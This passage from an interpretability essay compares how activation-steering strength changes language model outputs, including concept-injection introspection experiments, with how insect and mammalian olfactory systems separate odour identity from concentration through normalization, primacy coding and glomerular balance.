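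The bridge result is harder to interpret because Templeton and colleagues show only one steering strength. One strength isn't enough to tell whether the model first mentioned the bridge more often and then switched to speaking as the bridge, or where it switched. Even if the switch was sudden, both outputs would be about the same bridge. The model could be speaking as the bridge because "Golden Gate Bridge" was amplified to an extreme in a conversation where it had to describe something.

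The appendix to *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) shows one latent at three strengths. The model had to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and".

- With no steering, the model offered several endings, in which the nurse was sometimes "he" and sometimes "she".
- At a factor of 5, it wrote one ending and then explained that nursing had historically been a female-dominated profession.
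- At a factor of 12, it ignored the sentence and discussed the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

The latent was for awareness of gender bias, and both steered outputs are about gender in a profession, so the steered concept stayed the same even though the topic changed from nursing to teaching. Saturation predicts this, because the prompt's content has less relative weight as the coefficient grows.

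### How the most likely word can change twice

A model's preferred output can change more than once along a direction without any change in the concept. Suppose a prompt gives the words "fine", "sad" and "despair" scores of 3, 1 and −2, and each unit of steering adds 0, 1 and 2 to them. A softmax then produces these probabilities:

| Coefficient | "fine" | "sad" | "despair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
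| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2.5 | 27.4% | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 25.9% | 70.5% |

"Sad" becomes the most likely word when the coefficient exceeds 2, but "despair" is more likely above 3, even though the score for "sad" keeps rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern is typical in their simplified model, where the probability of most tokens rises to one peak and then falls, while that of the few tokens that gain most from the steering keeps rising. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier. In real models, the probabilities of concept-related tokens usually followed the same pattern.

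The points at which the most likely word changes also depend on the prompt. If the prompt had given "fine" a score of 5, "despair" would have overtaken it at a coefficient of 3.5, and "sad" would never have been the most likely word. A researcher who finds a boundary at 2 with one prompt but not with another shouldn't conclude that a range with its own meaning starts or ends there.

If the words were "French", "Basque" and "Korean", the same table would describe magnitude coding, as in the *Codebook Features* example. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from the curves alone, so they have to look at what the outputs mean.

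Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that at a coefficient of 200, the ten most likely tokens included "murderous" and "deadly" for the evil vector, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for the mathematics vector. This is some evidence that the direct effect of these vectors on the output still matches the original concept at a very high coefficient. However, the published lists are only selections, and the match was better for vectors added in middle or late layers than in early ones.

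### Injected concepts and what models report about them

The most suggestive evidence of separate ranges comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), which tested whether a model can report a change that researchers have made to its activations. To get a vector for poetry, for example, Lindsey took the activation on a request to talk about poetry and subtracted the average activation on requests to talk about other words. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one.

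The responses of Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, depended on the strength of the injection:

- At low strengths, the model typically denied that it had detected anything.
- At strengths of 2 and 4, it was most likely to report an injected thought and name it correctly.
- At higher strengths, the concept took over the response. After an injection of "vegetables", the model wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me".
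- At the highest strengths, it often produced garbled text.

In the middle range, the model didn't just express the concept more strongly. It switched from ordinary text to stating that something unusual was present. Even in the best layer and at the best strength, it succeeded on only about 20% of trials, but it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same vectors didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) reproduced the 20% rate in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

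The reports don't seem to depend on what a particular direction means at a particular range of strengths. Lindsey also injected random vectors, which produced reports in 9 of 100 trials once scaled to the length of a concept vector at strength 8. At strength 4, the negatives of concept vectors worked about as well as the originals. In both cases, the concepts the model named had no discernible pattern. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

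Lindsey suggests that a model may contain a mechanism for detecting activations that are unusual for the context. Such a mechanism couldn't depend on vector length alone, because random vectors had to be longer than concept vectors to be detected, and some concepts were easier to detect than others. Nobody had injected concepts during training, so the mechanism must have developed for another purpose, and some natural texts might activate it too.

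### Incoherence

At about 100 times a latent's maximum activation, Templeton and colleagues typically got nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. Saturation could explain this, because if the steering vector almost completely determines the activation at every position, the model makes nearly the same prediction at every step. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the loss on ordinary text levelled off at large coefficients, as expected if the activation saturates. In some cases the most likely token was a punctuation mark, and the concept became less common in the output before the coefficient reached its highest values.

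Performance declines well before that point. Durmus and colleagues saw a sharp drop in MMLU accuracy for all 29 latents outside the range from −5 to 5, and a similar drop on a test of medical questions. They used only nine factors and ten sampled answers per question, so they can't say exactly where each drop began. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that clamping latents in Phi-3 Mini to make it refuse harmful requests also lowered its scores in factual recall and reasoning. The model didn't refuse any of the test questions, so more frequent refusals can't explain the decline.

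### Three explanations for a change of behaviour

A second meaning at high magnitude is the least likely explanation for most of these changes. Clamping a latent at ten times its maximum puts it outside the range found in the SAE's training data, and the model could hardly have learned a separate meaning for strengths it never encountered. A rare text might exceed the recorded maximum, but probably not by a factor of ten.

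*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the Golden Gate label fits the latent's very high activations, but that the median text that activates the latent is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own ratings. If the weaker activations had a coherent meaning, clamping the latent to ten times its maximum activation would not reveal it.

A threshold in a later layer can explain sudden changes more easily, even if the direction represents only one property. For example, a neuron could switch on once the bridge signal is strong enough for the model to mention a bridge, and competition between possible words can produce several such switches. If this explanation is right, the switching point should move when the prompt makes other outputs more likely. The explanation fits the S-shaped curves and the rise and fall of individual tokens, but it doesn't explain why so many unrelated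 abilities decline.

Unfamiliar activations explain the general decline better than second meanings do. Durmus and colleagues warn that adding to a latent may put the model in an extreme or "ungrammatical" internal state. If second meanings caused the fall in MMLU accuracy, all 29 latents would have to change meaning at about the same factor. It seems more likely that later layers received combinations they had not learned to process, or that the question's share of the activation became too small. The reports after random injections also support the unfamiliar-activation explanation, because a random vector is unlikely to have one meaning at low strength and another at high strength.

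The two explanations can both be true. A detector for unusual activations would need a threshold, so in Lindsey's experiments an unfamiliar activation might cause a sharp change because a later layer responds to unfamiliarity.

### Comparing steered and natural activations

To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to compare a steered activation with natural ones at the same strength. They could choose a direction, group natural texts by their position along it after normalization, then steer a neutral text to each position. Random directions of the same length would serve as a control.

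| Explanation | Natural texts at the high position | Random directions of the same length | A prompt that favours other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second meaning | Share a new property and produce the new behaviour | Don't produce it | The boundary inside the network stays in place |
| Later threshold | Have more of the original property and also produce the behaviour | Usually don't produce it | The switching point moves |
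| Unfamiliar activation | Don't exist, or behave normally | Often cause similar disruption | Disruption depends mainly on distance from natural activations |

If the direction has a second meaning, we should expect a fixed boundary only in the layer that decodes that meaning. The wording of the output could still vary with the prompt, so the researchers would need to record that layer's activations as well as the output.

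For Lindsey's experiment, the comparison could use a passage entirely about poetry that, without any injection, reaches the same position along the direction as an injection at strength 2. If the model reported an injected thought there too, the strength alone would be enough to trigger the report. If it reported one only after an injection in an unrelated text, the mismatch with the context would be the more likely cause.

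Two activations can have the same position along a direction without being equally natural. A real text about the Golden Gate Bridge also activates latents for San Francisco, suspension bridges and tourism. Raising only the bridge latent on a neutral text leaves out these related latents, so the model may behave differently even at a strength well below the bridge latent's maximum.

Lowering a strong activation would avoid part of this problem. Durmus and colleagues propose multiplicative steering, which rescales latents that are already active instead of adding a constant everywhere. A researcher could choose a text on which the bridge latent is at 90% of its maximum and reduce it to 20%, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Under intensity coding, the model's output should become less specific to the bridge. If low values represented other landmarks, the output should shift towards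 those landmarks, even though the text still described the bridge. A failure to shift would be weaker evidence than a shift, because the other latents might be enough to keep the model on the subject of the bridge.

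## How sensory systems separate the identity of a stimulus from its intensity

Neuroscientists can give an animal more or less of the same stimulus, which varies the strength of a signal without forcing the brain into an artificial state. An animal might encounter an odour at ten times its usual concentration in nature, and should usually recognize it as the same odour. *Mushroom body output neurons MBON-a1/a2 define an odor intensity channel* cites evidence that rats can do this over a 50,000-fold range of intensity. In vision, light intensities vary by a factor of about ten billion.

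Recognising an odour across a wide range of concentrations is difficult because a receptor's response depends on both the odour and its concentration. Lazar, Liu and Yeh (2023), in *The functional logic of odor information processing in the Drosophila antennal lobe*, describe the two as multiplied together. If a receptor has a sensitivity of 4 to one odour and 1 to another, a dose of 2 of the first and a dose of 8 of the second both give a product of 8. Higher concentrations also activate less sensitive receptors, so concentration affects which neurons respond as well as how much they fire.

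Recordings from locusts show that a population of neurons can distinguish a change of odour from a change of concentration even when its individual neurons do not. About 800 projection neurons carry signals out of the locust's antennal lobe, the first relay for smell in the insect brain. Raising an odour's concentration changed the firing patterns of individual projection neurons much as switching to another odour did. Across many projection neurons, however, the patterns for one odour changed fairly continuously with concentration and formed a cluster separate from those of other odours. The next relay, the mushroom body, has about 50,000 Kenyon cells. Their responses were sparse and specific to particular odours, though changes in concentration affected some cells more than others.

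### Dividing each response by the total

One operation that helps to separate identity from intensity is divisive normalization, in which a neuron's response depends on its own input relative to the total input of a group. For neuron j with input Dⱼ, the usual equation is

Rⱼ = γDⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + ΣDₖⁿ)

The sum runs over the neurons in the group, including j. The constant γ sets the largest possible response, σ determines how much input it takes to approach that maximum, and an exponent n greater than 1 exaggerates differences between inputs. With all three constants equal to 1, inputs of 3 and 1 produce responses of 3/(1 + 4) = 0.60 and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20.

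| Odour and strength | Inputs | Responses | Total response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First odour, very weak | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.21, 0.07 | 0.29 |
| First odour, weak | 3, 1 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.80 |
| First odour, strong | 30, 10 | 0.73, 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Second odour, strong | 10, 30 | 0.24, 0.73 | 0.98 |

For the first odour, the ratio between the two responses is always 3, while the total levels off just below 1. After normalization, a threshold of 0.5 on the first neuron's response accepts the first odour at 3 and 30 and rejects the second odour at 10, which no single threshold on that neuron's input could do. The threshold still misses the first odour at its weakest, because σ then exceeds the total input and the division has little effect. A readout with access to both neurons could also compare their inputs directly, so normalization makes identity easier to read but adds no information about it.

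Similar arithmetic applies in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, where neurons respond best to edges or stripes of a particular orientation. Raising the contrast of a striped pattern multiplies a neuron's response to every orientation by the same factor, cⁿ/(σⁿ + cⁿ), where c is the contrast. Suppose a pattern can drive two neurons to at most 60 and 20 spikes per second. With σ = 10% and n = 2, they fire at 30 and 10 at a contrast of 10%, and at 54 and 18 at a contrast of 30%. The population's activity vector gets longer but keeps its direction. The first neuron's firing rate alone can't identify the orientation or the contrast, because the neuron would also fire at 30 for a less suitable orientation at a higher contrast.

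### Testing the equation in flies

Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010), in *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes*, tested normalization in the fruit fly's antennal lobe. The circuit is convenient because all receptor neurons with the same receptor connect to one compartment, called a glomerulus, and each projection neuron gets direct input from only one glomerulus. Other glomeruli mostly inhibit it. The researchers mixed a "private" odour, which activated only the receptor neurons of the glomerulus they were recording from, with a "public" odour, which activated many other receptor neurons but not these. They could then vary a projection neuron's direct input and its inhibition separately.

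The results fitted a version of the normalization equation:

R = Rmax × I^1.5 / (I^1.5 + σ^1.5 + s^1.5)

The input I is the firing rate of the projection neuron's own receptor neurons, and s is proportional to the activity of all the receptor neurons together. With σ = 10, an input of 10 produces 50% of the maximum response when s is 0 but only 21% when s is 20. An input of 100 produces 97% when s is 0 and 89% when s is 20. Inhibition therefore increases the input needed to approach the maximum response without lowering the maximum, and it reduces responses to weak inputs proportionally more than responses to strong ones. Drugs that blocked inhibition removed the effect.

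The equation predicted 95% of the variance in one glomerulus's responses to odours not used to fit it, and 87% in another's. This is strong evidence that the responses of projection neurons in these two glomeruli depend on little more than their own input and the total input. The evidence for the whole population is less direct because it comes from a simulation, in which Olsen and colleagues applied the equation to published responses of 24 receptor types to 176 odour stimuli. Without inhibition, the main direction of variation, which roughly followed stimulus intensity in the receptor data, accounted for 52% of the variance. With normalization, the main direction accounted for only 25%.

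Olsen and colleagues trained 19 classifiers, each a weighted sum with one threshold, to recognize one odour at three concentrations. The classifiers did best with normalized responses. But normalization was incomplete, since the strongest stimuli still produced considerably larger responses than the weakest. Olsen and colleagues suggest that this remaining difference may explain how flies can tell concentrations of the same odour apart.

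RMSNorm resembles divisive normalization but differs from it in important ways. With learned weights of 1, it turns both (3, 1) and (30, 10) into (1.34, 0.45), which removes the difference in overall strength. It also counts every entry equally in its divisor, whereas a model fitted to macaque recordings in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* needed a divisor that depended on orientation. *Perceptual resolution of ambiguity* describes recent models in which the task and context change which neurons contribute to the divisor. A transformer's residual stream also keeps the original vector when a layer reads a normalized copy, while the fly's projection neurons pass on only their normalized responses.

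### How the mouse cortex limits the effect of concentration

In mammals, the olfactory bulb corresponds roughly to the antennal lobe and sends its output to the piriform cortex. Bolding and Franks (2018), in *Recurrent cortical circuits implement concentration-invariant odor coding*, recorded from both areas at once in awake mice. They presented two odours at four concentrations each and four others at a single concentration. In the combined data from 94 bulb cells, population responses to two concentrations of one odour differed about as much as responses to two different odours. In the 330 cortical cells, responses to different concentrations of one odour differed significantly less than responses to different odours.

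The difference seems to come from inhibition that originates in the cortex. More than half of the cortical responses occurred within 60 milliseconds of inhalation. The cortex's principal cells then activated inhibitory cells, which suppressed further activity for the rest of the sniff, even though the bulb kept sending signals. Stronger odours produced more suppression.

To test this explanation, Bolding and Franks used a toxin that stopped about 60% of the principal cells from sending signals but left them able to respond to input from the bulb. Cortical responses became larger, lasted longer and rose steeply with concentration. Responses to two concentrations of one odour now differed as much as responses to two different odours. A linear classifier trained at some concentrations could hardly identify the odours at others, but it could distinguish the concentrations as well as before.

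The toxin also blocked signals from the cortex back to the bulb, which made the bulb's responses larger. That could have explained the result, so the researchers stimulated the bulb directly with light. A normal cortex responded briefly and then returned to its usual activity, while a cortex with the toxin kept firing for as long as the light was on. These experiments are good causal evidence that inhibition preserves odour identity in the cortical code. They don't show what the mice smelled, because the toxin also cut off the cortex's output, which made behavioural tests impossible. The conclusion about concentration also depends on only two odours.

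Even a normal piriform cortex retains information about odour intensity. *Complementary codes for odor identity and intensity in olfactory cortex* reports that a decoder could identify an odour just from which cells responded. Spike timing was the best guide to concentration, and adding the number of spikes did not help. But concentration could also be decoded reasonably well from which cells responded, so the codes for identity and concentration were only partly separate. *Odor identity coding by distributed ensembles of neurons* reports that in anaesthetized mice the pattern of cortical activity changed substantially with concentration, but the responses of a subpopulation were stable enough to identify the odour.

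A simulation in *A transformation from temporal to ensemble coding* shows how timing could record intensity while the set of active cells changes relatively little. Increasing the number of active glomeruli tenfold raised the number of responding cortical cells 1.8-fold and the total number of spikes 2.1-fold, but it raised the population's peak firing rate 5.7-fold. Stronger odours mainly made the cells fire closer together in time. An activation vector at one layer and token has no equivalent of spike timing, so a network would have to use other directions or the vector's length to record intensity separately there.

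### Reading only the earliest signals

Normalization preserves the ratios between inputs, but an odour's concentration can change those ratios. Suppose an odour produces inputs of (3, 0) at low concentration and (30, 10) at high concentration, because the second receptor responds only above a certain concentration. With the constants from the earlier example, the normalized responses are (0.75, 0) and (0.73, 0.24). The first neuron's response hardly changes, but the change in the second's could make the odour seem like a different one at high concentration.

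Wilson, Serrano and colleagues (2017), in *A primacy code for odor identity*, propose that the brain avoids this problem by identifying an odour from the few receptor types that respond first. The idea depends on the odour's concentration inside the nose rising during a sniff. In the following example, the concentration rises steadily for 200 milliseconds, and each receptor type becomes active when the concentration reaches its threshold.

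| Receptor type | Threshold | Active from, weak odour (peak of 4) | Active from, strong odour (peak of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50 ms | 5 ms |
| B | 2 | 100 ms | 10 ms |
| C | 10 | Never | 50 ms |
| D | 30 | Never | 150 ms |

Receptor types A and B respond first at both concentrations, so a code that uses only the first two types stays the same. Reading everything active in the first 100 milliseconds would not work as well, because it would include C when the odour is strong. The brain would need to stop reading after a certain number of receptor types rather than at a fixed time. The inhibition that Bolding and Franks found could do this, since the earliest responses trigger it and it starts sooner when they arrive sooner.

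Wilson and colleagues disrupted normal odour signals with artificial stimulation and found that animals could identify an odour from activity in the first 100 milliseconds after inhalation. In recordings from the olfactory bulb, the units whose responses did not change with concentration were also the earliest to respond. Both results fit primacy coding, but the brain may still use later signals even if the early ones are sufficient.

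Researchers disagree about how much primacy can explain. *The primacy model and the structure of olfactory space* argues that normalization is only a partial solution because it requires summing activity across all glomeruli, including those that respond late, and so seems too slow for decisions based on early signals. The disagreement may be smaller in the piriform cortex, where the same inhibition limits total activity and favours the earliest inputs.

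A stronger objection to primacy is that using few receptors discards information. Flies have about 50 types of receptor neuron, which allow 19,600 different sets of three and about 2.1 million sets of five. Using five types instead of three can add almost 7 bits, while doubling the number of available types to 100 can add only about 3 bits to a code that uses three. Zwicker (2019), in *Primacy coding facilitates effective odor discrimination when receptor sensitivities are tuned*, also found, in a model, that the information depended strongly on how many receptor types the code included and only weakly on how many the animal had. Mixtures are a particular difficulty because a strong odour may activate all the receptors that the code counts, so the code misses a weak odour that arrives at the same time.

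Receptor neurons can also adjust their own sensitivity. *Front-end Weber-Fechner gain control enhances the fidelity of combinatorial odor coding* models this adaptation in flies as a step before divisive normalization, so the system can use all the receptors without intensity dominating. But a neuron that has adapted to a background odour fires less to the same increase in concentration, which makes its response ambiguous. In recent experiments on flies, Brandão, Ramirez and colleagues found that feedback at the ends of the receptor neurons compensated for this. Calcium signals there responded the same way to increases in concentration whatever the background, although their responses to decreases still depended on it.

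### Why strong vinegar stops attracting flies

Sometimes an animal should treat a strong stimulus differently from a weak one. Semmelhack and Wang (2009), in *Select Drosophila glomeruli mediate innate olfactory attraction and aversion*, studied how fruit flies respond to cider vinegar, which smells of rotting fruit. They placed one hungry fly at a time in an arena with four air streams, one of which contained vinegar. A fly scored 100% if it stayed in the vinegar quadrant, 0% if it spent equal time in all four, and −100% if it never entered the vinegar quadrant.

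At 3 parts per million (ppm), the flies' average index was 75%, which corresponds to spending about 77% of the time near the vinegar. The index was slightly higher at 12 ppm but fell to 9% at 32 ppm, which corresponds to about 30% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. The flies were therefore close to indifferent at 32 ppm, although people often describe this change as a switch from attraction to repulsion. Jouandet and Gallio (2015) write in *Catching more flies with vinegar* that flies tend to ignore or avoid both very weak and very strong vinegar.

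Imaging supported the explanation that the stronger vinegar activated another glomerulus with an effect of its own. A glomerulus called DM5 did not respond at 12 ppm but responded strongly at 32 ppm, while the others showed only small to moderate increases. The alternative was that the glomeruli that attracted flies at low concentrations had the opposite effect when they became more active, which would resemble magnitude coding.

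Semmelhack and Wang used genetic methods to silence single glomeruli, or to restore one type of receptor neuron in flies that otherwise could not smell vinegar.

| Flies tested at 32 ppm | Response to vinegar |
|---|---|
| Normal | Nearly indifferent (9%) |
| DM5 silenced | Strongly attracted (87%) |
| Only DM5 restored | Repelled |
| DM1, an attractive glomerulus, silenced | Repelled |
| Only DM1 restored | Attracted |

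DM1 still attracted flies at the concentration that normally left them indifferent, and DM5 alone was enough to repel them. The same was true of another odorant, ethyl butyrate, which gave an index of 65% with only DM1 restored and −34% with only DM5. When Semmelhack and Wang gave the DM5 neurons an extra receptor to make them sensitive to weaker vinegar, attraction fell at 12 ppm, so lowering DM5's threshold had lowered the concentration at which behaviour changed.

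### A change of direction that looks like a change of magnitude

Population activity changes direction when a new glomerulus becomes active. In a simplified version with one attractive and one aversive glomerulus, vinegar at three concentrations might produce the activities (3, 0), (6, 0) and (8, 5). The first two vectors differ only in length, while the third points 32 degrees away from them. If a later neuron adds the attractive glomerulus's activity and subtracts 1.6 times the aversive one's, it gets 3, 6 and 0. The weights are the same at every concentration, so one linear readout explains the whole change in behaviour.

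A researcher who measured only the activity along the direction of (8, 5) would see positions of 2.5, 5.1 and 9.4. The first two would correspond to attraction and the third to indifference, so this direction would seem to change meaning at high magnitude, but the second dimension shows that it doesn't. A researcher could make the same mistake with an artificial network by increasing a property of the input, such as how strongly a text expresses an opinion, and assuming that the activation moves in a straight line.

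Other cases fit the idea that concentration changes the balance between several types of cell. In *Receptors underlying an odorant's valence across concentrations in Drosophila larvae*, Perry, Clark and colleagues (2024) describe the odorant (E)-2-hexenal as repellent to larvae at low concentrations and attractive at high ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. They investigated olfactory neurons with opposing effects on behaviour. Hunger can also change the balance while the odour stays the same, so a particular concentration has no fixed meaning for the fly. *Starvation promotes concerted modulation of appetitive olfactory behavior via parallel neuromodulatory circuits* found that hunger makes the receptor neurons of DM5 less sensitive and those of DM1 more so, which increases a fly's attraction to strong vinegar.

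For people, concentration can change the quality of an odour as well as its pleasantness, and some odorants smell floral at low concentrations and faecal at high ones. A plausible explanation is that higher concentrations also activate less sensitive receptors, but the experiments on flies measured approach and avoidance, not what an odour smelled like. Damage to the medial temporal lobe can impair people's ability to judge an odour's identity or quality while leaving them able to detect it and rate its intensity. The human brain therefore seems to process odour quality and intensity at least partly separately, even though concentration affects both.

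### Could one type of cell change its meaning?

The vinegar experiments don't rule out that firing strength matters within a single type of neuron. Gao, Clandinin and Luo (2015), in *Extremely Sparse Olfactory Inputs Are Sufficient to Mediate Innate Aversion in Drosophila*, blocked the output of all olfactory receptor neurons in flies and then restored particular types. Even single types that earlier work had classified as neutral were enough to produce aversion. They suggest that aversion may depend on the pattern of activity within a receptor neuron type rather than on which types are active or how many. This is the strongest challenge to the idea that each glomerulus has one fixed effect. But a pattern of activity can include timing as well as firing rate. Showing magnitude coding would require evidence that the same neurons produce different behaviours at low and high firing rates.

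Later stages of the fly's olfactory system contain neurons that respond most to a middle range of intensity, like the range detectors that ReLUs can form. According to *A model for non-monotonic intensity coding*, the responses of receptor and projection neurons mostly rise with odor concentration, while those of some Kenyon cells and lateral horn neurons rise and then fall. One model produces these peaks by combining excitation with inhibition that depends more on the most sensitive projection neurons.

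Such cells would be useful because animals readily learn associations with an odour at a particular intensity. A fly could learn that a medium concentration predicts food and a high one does not, and so behave differently in the two ranges. This is closer to magnitude coding than the vinegar result, but the ranges still represent different amounts of one odour, and the fly has to learn what each amount predicts. Concentration also changes which glomeruli are active, so researchers would have to vary the firing rate of a single glomerulus to find out whether these cells respond to that rate or to a change in the overall pattern.
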